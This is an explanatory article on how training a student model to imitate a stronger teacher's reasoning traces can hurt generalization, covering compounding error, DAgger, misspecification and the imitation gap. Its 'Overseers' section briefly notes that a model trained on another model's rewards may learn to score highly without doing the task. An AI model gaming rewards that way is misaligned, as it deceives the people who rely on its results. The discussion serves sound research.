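# Why imitating a more capable model's reasoning can damage generalization

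## What copying another model's reasoning involves

A large language model can learn to reason by imitation. Developers collect worked solutions from a stronger model or human experts and train a weaker model to reproduce them. The written steps that lead to an answer or verdict are called a trace. The source of the traces is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. When the teacher is also a model, the practice is called distillation. It is cheap and widely used, and the student usually gets better at the kind of problem it practised on. In a few experiments, though, students performed worse after this training than before it, even when every trace led to the right answer.

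### How a model learns from a trace

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numerals or symbols. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling program draws one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole output is therefore a product:

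$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$, and each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat text generation as a series of decisions. The text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the model is a policy, or a rule for choosing actions. This connects language models to an older theory of imitation learning, in which training a policy to predict an expert's recorded actions is called behaviour cloning.

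Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on traces is behaviour cloning applied to text. If $y^{e}$ is the teacher's trace, the student's loss on it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y^{e}|} \log \pi_\theta(y^{e}_t \mid x, y^{e}_{<t})$$

averaged over all the traces in the dataset. A token to which the student already gave a probability near 1 costs almost nothing, and an unlikely one costs a lot. Training changes $\theta$ so as to bring the total down.

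In an invented example, the prompt is 17 × 6 and the teacher wrote "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, 60 + 42 = 102", which is seventeen tokens if each number, sign and comma counts as one. The student normally does such problems in one step, so it gives "10" only a 5% chance as the first token. It gives 80% to the first "42", 90% to "102", and 99% to each of the other fourteen tokens. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which is 3.00 for the opening "10", 0.22 for the first "42", 0.11 for "102", and 0.14 for the other fourteen combined. The total is about 3.5, which means the student had roughly a 3% chance of writing exactly this trace.

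Most of that loss comes from the choice of method, where the student's own habit might have worked just as well, and very little comes from the multiplication, where it could actually make a mistake. The formula treats both cases the same way. *RASFT* (2026), which proposes a gentler variant of SFT, criticizes the loss more generally for weighting every token of a trace equally, even though the trace is only one possible route to the answer.

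The student also makes each prediction with the teacher's text in front of it. By the time it has to predict "102", a correct 42 is already on the page. In use it reads its own text, and if it has just written 48, no example has shown it how to recover. (The growth of such slips over a long trace is compounding error.)

Along with its text, a teacher model can provide the probabilities it assigned to all possible tokens at each step, which show the student how close the second-best choice was. Most reasoning distillation uses only the text. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) explains that the makers of proprietary models often withhold these probabilities, and that models from different families split text into different tokens, so their probabilities do not correspond. Usually, the teacher solves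 a set of problems, the developers discard every trace whose final answer is wrong, and the student trains on the rest.

### Who writes the traces

The teacher is most often a stronger model, because step-by-step solutions written by people are expensive. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) calls their cost prohibitive. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, adds that these solutions carry human biases and that a model that copies them cannot outperform the people who wrote them. The last claim is more a hypothesis than a finding, but it shaped how DeepSeek trained the model.

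The student can also supply its own traces. It attempts each problem several times, a program keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, and the student trains on those. In practice the sources are mixed. According to DeepSeek-AI's first report on its R1 model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the starting data included outputs from an earlier DeepSeek model that human annotators had tidied up.

Whether the traces come from the model being trained matters for the theory. Zhao and colleagues define on-policy data as traces sampled from the student in its current state, and off-policy data as everything else. Human traces, teacher traces, and even traces from an earlier copy of the student are off-policy. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports experiments that change only the source of the traces. The student starts from the same checkpoint, the teacher stays fixed, and the loss compares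 the two models' probabilities in the same way. When the student generates the traces and the teacher scores each token, the method is on-policy distillation.

Off-policy traces can show the student something it would almost never have produced, while on-policy traces cover the situations it actually gets into. Thinking Machines' research post *On-Policy Distillation* compares off-policy learning to watching a chess grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but come in positions a novice will rarely reach. The choice of data can matter even when the loss stays the same. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) aimed to shorten a model's traces. SFT on continually resampled traces did so and kept accuracy, while SFT on a fixed dataset shortened them only modestly and lost a good deal of accuracy.

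Reinforcement learning on final answers needs no teacher's trace. The model attempts a question many times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. Guo and colleagues sampled sixteen attempts per question and weighted each by subtracting the group's average reward from its own reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four of the sixteen are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. This is a form of outcome supervision, because the steps before the answer are not graded. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The drawback is that a trace of many thousands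 of tokens receives only one number as feedback, which does not show where a mistake occurred.

### What generalization can mean

Papers use "generalization" for three different achievements: success on harder problems of the same kind, transfer to other domains, and retention of abilities the model already had. A student that has copied traces on school algebra, for example, might solve olympiad problems, write better computer programs, or still follow instructions as well as it did before.

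A student model can improve on the kind of task it was trained on while getting worse at others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on mathematics traces from a larger Qwen model, keeping only those with correct answers. The student's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 13.0 to 52.0. Its score fell from 29.7 to 21.9 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and from 69.2 to 42.3 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. But it gained thirteen points on graduate-level science questions. Reinforcement learning on the same mathematics questions raised all of these scores, so the questions themselves cannot have caused the declines.

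### Worse than what?

A loss must also be measured against a baseline, which can be the student before training or the same student trained on different data, such as shorter solutions or a weaker teacher's traces. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much these two comparisons can differ. They too started from Qwen3-14B-Base and trained copies of it on different sets of mathematics solutions.

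| Training data | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Teacher's full traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| Same solutions with the thinking removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath, a public set of solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 52.8 |

On IFEval, the student scored nearly five points higher after training on the full traces than with no training, but nearly three points lower than after training on simpler data. Copying the teacher's thinking therefore hurt instruction-following only in comparison with the simpler data. Training on NuminaMath, which stands in for low-quality data here, produced lower scores than either alternative on all three tests.

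Studies report different baselines, and some omit the student's performance before distillation. An influential experiment on strong and weak teachers compared students only after distillation. When Kajitsuka and colleagues added the original students to the same charts, they found that most of the distilled students had become worse at mathematics, so the experiment was mostly comparing how much harm each teacher did.

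One also cannot use a baseline from another paper. Huan et al. measured a score of 29.7 on LiveCodeBench for an untrained model, while Ren et al. measured 37.5 for the same model. Prompts, length limits and sampling settings all affect these scores, so only comparisons within a single study are safe.

Most of the scores above are averages over single attempts, or pass@1. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If every attempt at a question independently has a 5% chance of success, pass@1 is 5% and pass@64 is $1 - 0.95^{64}$, about 96%. With a large k, pass@k roughly indicates what a model can solve at all, rather than what it solves reliably. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) used it to check that a teacher model had something to teach its students. The teacher, QwQ-32B, solved 76.7% of the AIME 2025 problems within 64 attempts per problem,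 while two small students solved 43.3% and 56.7% within 256.

The measure also separates finding new solutions from producing existing ones more consistently. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested many published models under one set-up. In its AIME 2024 results, S1.1-7B, which had copied a larger model's traces, beat its starting point by 5.7 points at pass@1 and by 13.5 at pass@10. DeepScaleR, which was trained with reinforcement learning, gained 9.0 at pass@1 and only 0.2 at pass@10. Copying seems to have brought new solutions within reach, whereas reinforcement learning seems mostly to have made the model more consistent at what it could already do. The comparison covers only two models and one short contest, so it is suggestive at best.

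### Copying often works

The best-known success came with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek used SFT alone to train smaller open models on about 800,000 samples it had assembled while building R1, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning traces. After this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 55.5% on AIME 2024 and Qwen2.5-14B reached 69.7%, compared with 79.8% for R1.

These gains remain when the student is compared with its untrained version. In the retests in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, the 7B model scored 20.7% before distillation and 52.3% after. The untrained version had a much shorter length limit, which presumably exaggerates the gain, and the contest is so small that scores varied by several points between random seeds. But these two problems are unlikely to account for all of a rise of more than thirty points. Copying also outperformed reinforcement learning.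 A 32B Qwen model scored 47.0% after DeepSeek ran large-scale reinforcement learning directly on it, while a 32B student trained only to copy R1's traces scored 72.6%. These models are now old, and Thinking Machines cite a score of 86% for a later 8B student distilled from a newer version of R1.

Copying can produce very large gains, but Kajitsuka and colleagues saw losses in students from the same Qwen2.5 family on the same kind of problem. Their students had already been through instruction training, their traces came from different teachers, and they used a much smaller set of problems. Any of these might explain the different results.

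### Overseers

The answer matters beyond mathematics contests because there are tasks that no program can mark. Reinforcement learning worked for Guo and colleagues where a rule could check the model's answer, but they know of no equally dependable check for tasks like writing. If another model assigns the rewards instead, the model in training may learn to earn high rewards without doing the task.

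An overseer is a model or person that judges another model's work to guide training or use. Some overseers judge only the outcome, while others judge each step. Ke and colleagues note that assessing the quality of reasoning is hard even for people. A natural plan is to have experts write out how they reached their verdicts and train the overseer on those traces. A bare "this proof is wrong" contains little information, and an overseer can get it right by guessing. A trace records what the expert checked, in what order, and where the fault was. An overseer that writes such traces also gives people something to inspect when they doubt a verdict.

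But this is SFT on traces from a more capable source. The expert may immediately spot an error that the overseer could not have found in a hundred attempts, and the loss will still train the overseer to say the error is there. Thinking Machines, citing Gudibande et al. (2023), warns that a student can learn a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. If the student solves contest problems, wrong final answers soon reveal this. But an overseer may have to judge work that has no answer key, where a confident, well-written but wrong verdict could be mistaken for expertise.

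## Theory: how small errors grow along a chain of reasoning

When a student model makes an error in its own reasoning, it has to continue from a line that appears in none of the teacher's traces. Robotics researchers encountered the same problem earlier. If a car learns to steer from recordings of a good driver, almost all of its training data comes from the middle of the road, so it has no example of steering back when it drifts towards the edge. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

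### The quadratic bound

Suppose a task takes $H$ steps. At each step, the student chooses an action based on its current state and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. In text generation, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and a step can be a token or a line of working. Let $\varepsilon$ be the rate at which the student's choice differs from the teacher's, averaged over the states the teacher visits. Developers can estimate this rate by testing the student on held-out teacher traces.

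Until its first slip, the student has done everything the expert would have done, so it is in a state the expert would have reached. Its error rate there is the one that the developers measured. Adding up the chances of a first slip at each of the $H$ steps gives at most $H\varepsilon$. After the slip, the training data offer no guarantee about what the student will do. The worst case is that it pays the full cost of 1 on every remaining step, and there are at most $H$ of those. The expected extra cost is therefore at most $H\varepsilon$ times $H$:

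$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{expert}) + \varepsilon H^2$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of a run. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, as when a program labels $H$ unrelated photographs, the extra cost would be only $\varepsilon H$. The additional factor of $H$ comes from compounding errors.

No bound that holds for every problem can improve on this one by more than a constant factor. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) quotes a formula from Kääriäinen (2006) for a sequence in which the learner predicts each output from the one before. If the error rate is 0.001 when the previous output is correct, the formula gives about 284 wrong outputs in a sequence of 1,000, compared with one if mistakes were independent.

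### A trace of 1,000 steps

Take a trace of 1,000 steps in which the student has a 0.001 chance of slipping at each step. The chance of no slip at all is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If the student never repairs a slip, it is on course at step $t$ only if it got every step so far right, so the expected number of steps off course is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{1000} \left(1 - 0.999^{t}\right) \approx 368$$

If the student instead gets back on course after five steps, it slips about once per trace and spends about five steps off course. The same calculation gives the following results for other lengths.

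| Steps in the trace | Chance of no slip | Steps off course without repair | Steps off course if repair takes five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 368 | 5 |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 9,001 | 50 |

If the student cannot repair its errors, lengthening the trace from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies the loss by 75. Growth slows after that because the student cannot be off course for more steps than the trace has. If the student can repair its errors, a trace ten times as long produces about ten times the loss. The error rate is the same in every case, so both students would get the same score on a test that uses the teacher's own traces.

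The quadratic growth applies to tasks that penalize every step off course, but some tasks are scored only on the final result. A contest problem earns one mark for the final answer, and an overseer's trace ends in one verdict. Errors can change only that one result, so the extra failure rate is at most the probability of slipping at all, which is no more than $H\varepsilon$. The student that never repairs anything could still fail on 63% of its 1,000-step problems.

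### DAgger: labels for the student's own states

The natural remedy is to collect examples of the states that the student actually reaches. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (for Dataset Aggregation), does this in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first student trains on the recordings.
2. The student performs the task, and a program records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action it would have taken there.
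4. The newly labelled states join all the earlier ones in a single dataset.
5. A new student trains on the whole dataset, and the process returns to step 2.

If a student has written "7 × 6 = 48", an expert might write "that should be 42", and the next student trains on the correction. Ross and colleagues also let the expert take some of the actions in early rounds, because a poor first student may reach situations that a better one never would. After the last round, the developers keep whichever student did best on validation runs. In tests, DAgger beat earlier methods on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. On-policy distillation is a descendant of DAgger.

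### Recoverability

How much DAgger helps depends on whether anyone can undo a mistake. Let the student take one wrong action, and let the expert take over immediately afterwards. Write $Q^{*}(s,a)$ for the total cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and leaving every later step to the expert. The damage from a single wrong action is then

$$Q^{*}(s,a) - Q^{*}(s,a^{*}) \le u$$

where $a^{*}$ is the expert's action and $u$ is the largest value that this difference takes in any state the student reaches. A problem is recoverable when $u$ stays small however long the task is.

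Ross and colleagues prove that a student with error rate $\varepsilon$ on its own states, rather than the expert's, loses at most $uH\varepsilon$. Suppose the student acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes. Raising $t$ from 0 to $H$ hands the run from the expert to the student one step at a time. Each handover matters only if the student would choose differently from the expert at that step, and then it adds at most $u$ to the loss. Summing over the $H$ handovers gives $uH\varepsilon$. With $u = 5$ in the 1,000-step example, the bound is 5, which matches the table. If one wrong step ruins all that follow, $u$ is as large as $H$ and the bound is quadratic in $H$ again.

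In use, the student has to repair its own slips, so it is not enough that the expert could repair them. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives problems in which one good action undoes any slip, yet behaviour cloning can still lose on the order of $\varepsilon H^2$. When a repair takes $k$ steps, DAgger's loss is of order $k\varepsilon H$. When no repair exists, any method's loss can be quadratic in $H$. These examples concern students that cannot match the expert exactly, and this restriction matters a great deal.

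A model can recover from some errors in its written reasoning more easily than others. It can correct a wrong product on the next line with a few tokens. A false lemma is harder to recover from because every step after it may be locally valid, with no visible sign of an error. An overseer that decides early that a sound proof is flawed could spend the rest of its trace explaining a flaw that does not exist. Once the model has given its final answer or verdict, it can no longer correct its errors.

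### When asking the expert does not help

The classical bound shows that behaviour cloning can do badly. It leaves open whether a cleverer method could always do better. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that on the bad example in Ross and Bagnell's paper, behaviour cloning performs perfectly after a single demonstration. They constructed harder problems and proved that, with $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible states and $N$ demonstrations, every method must on some problem fall short of the expert by an amount of order

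$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|H^2}{N}$$

The result holds even if the student can ask the expert what to do in the states it visits during $N$ runs of its own. Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate when the expert always acts the same way in the same state, so DAgger cannot improve on behaviour cloning in the worst case.

The reason is that $N$ runs will probably miss some rare states. A student that reaches one doesn't know what the expert would do there or where any action leads, and it can't recover from a wrong guess. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) show in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that the chance of such a mistake is about $|\mathcal{S}|/N$ at each step. The chance of having made one by step $t$ is therefore about $|\mathcal{S}|t/N$, and summing over all $H$ steps produces the $H^2$ growth. A student that knows in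 advance where each action leads can plan a way back, which reduces the growth to $H^{1.5}$.

These results are consistent with the guarantee for DAgger, because $u$ is about as large as $H$ in these problems. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) analyses a version of DAgger that needs no more data than behaviour cloning, even without recoverability.

A language model applies the same parameters at every step, so practice with multiplication early in a trace improves multiplication later in it. The worst case doesn't fit language models in this respect, because it treats each step as a separate thing to learn, and seeing the expert's choice at step 3 doesn't help at step 300.

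### Why length need not matter

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed behaviour cloning with the log loss, the negative log-probability that SFT minimizes, and found conditions under which longer tasks are no harder to imitate.

The central idea is to analyze the whole trace at once. Suppose the expert always writes the same trace for a given prompt, and the student's total log loss on a trace averages $L$. Then the student reproduces the expert's whole trace with probability at least $e^{-L}$, and departs from it with probability at most $1 - e^{-L}$, which is no more than $L$. If the total reward for the task cannot exceed $R$, the student falls short of the expert by at most $RL$ on average, a bound that does not explicitly depend on the length $H$.

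How small $L$ can become depends on the data. Let $\Pi$ be a finite set of policies that the student could learn, and suppose that the expert's policy is one of them. After $n$ independent demonstrations, the shortfall is, with high probability, at most of order

$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

The logarithm $\log|\Pi|$ measures how much the student has to learn. $R$ can grow with length if the task gives a reward at every step, and $\log|\Pi|$ can grow with length if each step needs its own parameters. The four combinations of these conditions give the following growth with length.

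| | One reward for the whole task | A reward at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Same parameters at every step | No growth | $H$ |
| Separate parameters for each step | $H$ | $H^2$ |

The worst-case problems of Rajaraman and colleagues belong in the bottom right corner, while reasoning by a language model belongs in the top left, at least in theory. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a program marks a task right or wrong, the total reward stays fixed however long the trace becomes.

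Longer traces did worse in the 1,000-step example because the example held the error rate at 0.001 whatever the length. Under the conditions of the theorem, the error rate per token falls as traces get longer, because each trace contains more tokens to learn from. If $L$ is 0.1, the student matches the expert at least 90% of the time, whether the trace has 100 tokens or 10,000. Its average loss per token is 0.001 for the short trace and 0.00001 for the long one. In Foster, Block and Misra's experiments, which included Atari games, the student's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

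When the teacher samples its text, as language models usually do, the student has no single trace to match. The guarantee for this case compares the two models' probabilities over whole traces. Its error bound shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, but it still doesn't depend directly on trace length.

Distillation is most likely to violate the condition that some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the teacher. Viano and colleagues regard this violation, called misspecification, as typical. More data then can't reduce the loss below a certain level, and a small mismatch at every token adds up to a large $L$ over a long trace. They accept that the apparent advantage of querying the expert disappears when the condition holds.

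The quality of the demonstrations matters too. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies a student that sees only a corrupted version of the expert. The data needed to learn from a fixed dataset can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, while learning on the student's own runs (on-policy learning) avoids this. For example, if one action in a hundred is wrong, a run of 1,000 actions has about one chance in 23,000 of containing no error, so the dataset will rarely show the later stages of a clean run. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, add that the on-policy guarantee applies when the pattern of corruption is known. This condition is hard to meet for reasoning traces, because developers can discard wrong final answers but seldom know which intermediate steps are bad.

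### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Imitation error can grow much faster than the quadratic bound when states and actions are real numbers, such as a robot's positions and forces. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves this for some stable systems, in which small disturbances die away exponentially fast, even when the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic. For any student whose policy is also smooth and deterministic, the error when it acts alone exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

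The proof uses two possible systems and an expert for each. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other. The demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell the two systems apart, so a student that tries to imitate the expert risks making the system unstable, after which small errors multiply. Doing nothing would be safe but would imitate the expert poorly. A student can avoid this instability by using a more complicated policy, such as one that commits to several actions at a time, or by learning from demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states.

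These lower bounds do not carry over to text, because a student can often match an expert's token exactly but can almost never do so with a steering angle. The theory for discrete actions depends on the student being able to match the expert's choice exactly with high probability. Simchowitz and colleagues draw the same contrast, noting that compounding error grows at most polynomially with length when a student clones discrete tokens. The chance of a flawless trace can still shrink exponentially, as the 1,000-step table shows, but a trace can contain errors and still reach the right answer.

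### Exposure bias in generated text

A language model is trained to continue text written by people, but when it generates, it continues its own text. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*, and for years many assumed that it made long outputs deteriorate. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption on a transformer trained on Wikipedia. They gave it openings from real articles and openings it had generated itself, then scored the continuations. If errors accumulate, the continuations of real openings should be clearly better, and their advantage should grow with the length of the opening.

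For openings of 20 to 60 words, the two scores hardly differed, with ratios between 0.998 and 1.008 on five measures of quality and diversity. Shuffling the words of the real openings produced ratios of 1.06 to 1.10, so the method could detect damage. Even after shuffled openings, the model wrote fairly good text, which He and colleagues call self-recovery.

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion, using a measure from imitation-learning theory. A model that makes $\varepsilon$ errors per step on correct text should make $l\varepsilon$ errors over $l$ steps if errors don't accumulate. The measure is the percentage by which the actual number of errors exceeds $l\varepsilon$. In the 1,000-step example, it would be about 400% with repair and nearly 37,000% without. Errors did accumulate in the experiments, but perplexity, a standard score for predicting existing text,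 failed to capture this. This is expected, because a perplexity test always gives the model correct text to predict from.

The disagreement is probably partly due to the kind of text. A Wikipedia article can continue in many acceptable ways, and a slightly odd sentence does not make the next one wrong. An error in a calculation is more likely to make later steps wrong. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for reasoning traces. It examined a 4B student that had already trained on a teacher's traces, and compared the student's next-token probabilities after its own text with those after the teacher's. The difference grew as the traces got longer. But this is weak evidence of growing error, because the likely next words differ between two different texts even when both are correct.

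Their training experiment bears more closely on repair. The student writes a trace while the teacher monitors how probable each step is. When a step looks too improbable, a program goes back to the last safe point and has the teacher continue. The training example keeps the student's bad steps, followed by a transition and the teacher's correction, so it contains the kind of recovery that ordinary traces lack. Training on these examples raised average performance on reasoning tasks by roughly 3%. The gain suggests that training on traces without repairs does some harm. However, the new traces also contain more of the student's own writing, which might help for other reasons.

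Wang and colleagues also found that a teacher's guidance can become uninformative when it reads a student's flawed text, because such text is unfamiliar to the teacher too. DAgger's guarantee assumes that the expert can give a good label in any state the student reaches. A human expert may manage this after a wrong multiplication, but would find it much harder after three pages of confused argument.

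### What compounding error leaves unexplained

Compounding error can explain why a student that predicts a teacher's traces very well still fails when it writes its own, and why the failures might become more common on longer problems. It also explains why examples of recovery should help more than additional flawless solutions. It does much less to explain why a student would end up worse than before training. All the bounds compare the student with the expert, and a student can improve greatly and still fall far short of the expert.

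The argument might also explain a net loss on mathematics like the one Kajitsuka and colleagues found. Before training, a student may solve problems by short routes on which it seldom makes mistakes. Imitation would replace these with the teacher's longer routes, on which the student often makes mistakes and cannot recover. But length alone is a poor predictor of harm. Ren and colleagues' student did far better at contest mathematics after training on full traces than after training on the same solutions without the thinking. Long thinking traces often include the teacher's checks and corrections, so they may teach the student some of the error correction that the classical theory assumes it lacks.

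The theory also does not predict damage outside the task. Small errors along a mathematics trace do not explain why Huan and colleagues' student got worse at following instructions.

The largest gap concerns the error rate $\varepsilon$. The classical bound takes it as given, and the log-loss result makes it small by assuming that the student can learn to act as the teacher does. If a trace depends on a step that the student cannot carry out, the student will get that step wrong even when given the teacher's correct earlier steps, with no previous errors to compound.

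## Theory: when the student cannot do what the teacher did

The log-loss guarantee requires a student that can reproduce the teacher, and distillation often violates this condition. The student may be too small to represent the teacher's policy, or the teacher's output may depend on information the student doesn't have. Training still finds the student with the lowest loss, but that student can be much worse than the best one available, and sometimes worse than the student before training.

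### Misspecification and the next-token barrier

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compare a student with its teacher by the probabilities they give to whole traces. If the teacher writes trace $y$ with probability $p(y)$ and the student writes it with probability $q(y)$, the squared Hellinger distance between them is

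$$D^2(p,q) = \sum_y \left(\sqrt{p(y)} - \sqrt{q(y)}\right)^2$$

This is 0 when the two models give every trace the same probability, and 2 when they have no trace in common. If the teacher chooses between two traces 50% and 50% of the time, and the student 60% and 40%, the squared distance is about 0.01. If a grader gives every trace a mark between 0 and 1, the student's average mark is at most $D$ below the teacher's, where $D$ is the distance before squaring. Here $D$ is about 0.1, so the student loses at most about ten percentage points.

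Suppose no student reproduces the teacher exactly, and the best one has a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the teacher. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that next-token training, however much data it uses, can produce a student whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2 H$, where $H$ is the number of tokens in a trace. If $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.0001, the best student loses at most one percentage point. With traces of 1,000 tokens, the trained student can have a squared distance of around 0.1, which allows a loss of about thirty points.

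The proof involves a choice between only two students, and a numerical example shows the problem. Every trace has 1,000 tokens. Geometry problems make up 0.01% of prompts and algebra problems make up 7%, and both students handle all other prompts perfectly. Student A is also perfect at algebra, but on geometry it chooses between two possible tokens by a coin toss at every step. Student B is perfect at geometry, but gets the first token wrong on a fifth of the algebra problems.

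| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all prompts it fails | 0.01% | 1.4% |
| Log loss on a trace of its weak subject | 693 | 0.22 |
| Average log loss over all prompts | 0.069 | 0.016 |

Training picks student B, which fails 140 times as often as student A. When student A fails a geometry problem, it gets one answer wrong, but the log loss adds a penalty for each of the thousand tokens in the trace. Doubling the length of the traces would double the penalty without making the failure any worse. In distillation, a few long traces far beyond the student's ability could therefore outweigh, in the loss, many problems it would otherwise get right.

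A close token-by-token fit to the teacher can be a poor guide to performance in practice too. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila et al., 2026) trained a 3B student on the probabilities of a 7B teacher. Adding a loss on single tokens sampled from the teacher made the student match the teacher less closely on the teacher's text but score higher on benchmarks. With the added loss, the mismatch increased by a smaller amount when the student went from the teacher's text to writing its own, which more than made up for the worse fit.

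Changing the loss on each token cannot remove the problem entirely. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for every method that adds up a loss over tokens, there is some problem where the trained student's squared distance is larger than the best student's by a factor of order $H$. The result also covers some online methods, such as Forward, which trains a separate policy for each step of a task. However, the problem in the proof uses separate parameters at every position, unlike a language model, and the best student's squared distance is only $2^{-H}$, so even $H$ times as much is negligible. They leave open whether other interactive methods can do better.

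In principle, a method called the ρ-estimator avoids this problem. It compares each candidate student with its strongest rival on whole traces, and no single trace can add more than 1 to the comparison, so one trace the student can't reproduce no longer dominates. The chosen student's squared distance from the teacher is within a constant factor of the smallest among the candidates. However, the method has to search over all candidates and, for each one, all rivals. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can come near a constant factor, even for a simple family of models with fixed features. This hardness result doesn't rule out smaller improvements, and it doesn't apply when the learner can read the teacher's probabilities, as developers can with an open-weight teacher.

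### The imitation gap

A larger student would solve some of these problems, but size does not help if the teacher acts on information that the student cannot see. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a row of squares that has a goal at either the left or the right end. The teacher starts in the middle, sees the goal, and walks straight to it. The student also starts in the middle but sees only the adjacent squares.

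A sensible student would walk to one end and turn back if the goal was not there. The expert never does this because it doesn't need to search. It goes left from the middle in half of its demonstrations and right in the other half, so the student with the lowest loss goes each way with probability 1/2. The student wanders at random until it comes within sight of an end. The average number of steps to the goal is then as follows.

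| Distance from the middle to each end | Expert | Student that searches | Student that imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 91 |
| 100 | 100 | 199 | 9,901 |

Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the teacher's policy and the one the student learns the imitation gap. They prove that a student flexible enough to learn any policy based on what it sees will learn the teacher's average behaviour:

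$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(s) \mid \text{the student sees } o\right]$$

The average runs over all the situations $s$ that look the same to the student. More demonstrations only make the estimate of this average more precise. Expert labels on the student's own path help against compounding error, but they do not help here, because the expert still points towards the goal wherever the student is in the middle of the row.

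Imitating such an expert can be worse than doing nothing. In another of their examples, the student faces ten doors. One opens only with a code and always gives a reward of 1. Of the other nine, one gives 2 and eight give −2, and their positions change every time. The expert knows which door gives 2 and opens it. The imitator doesn't know, so it picks one of the nine at random and averages −1.56. Later training on rewards would have to undo this habit before the student could find the code by chance, so Weihs and colleagues conclude that starting with imitation is strictly worse here than starting without it.

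*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar choice between two doors. One hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a penalty of 100. The student can listen for the tiger for a penalty of 1. The expert already knows where the tiger is, so no demonstration includes listening. If later rewards are not discounted, an imitator averages −45, while a student that listens first and hears correctly gets 9.

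As a remedy, Weihs and colleagues propose imitating the teacher selectively. During training, an auxiliary model tries to predict the teacher's actions from what the student can see. The student imitates the teacher where these predictions succeed and learns from rewards elsewhere. This method did better than pure imitation and pure reinforcement learning on their navigation and grid tasks, but it requires a reward.

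### Hidden computation in a trace

A language model usually reads the same prompt as its teacher, so it is less obvious what the teacher could know that the student doesn't. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) argues that this gap does not arise with an ordinary external teacher, because its predictions depend only on text the student can also read. This is correct about information, but a stronger model can also do more computation before it writes the next token. If the student cannot do that computation, the result is as unavailable to it as text that only the teacher can read.

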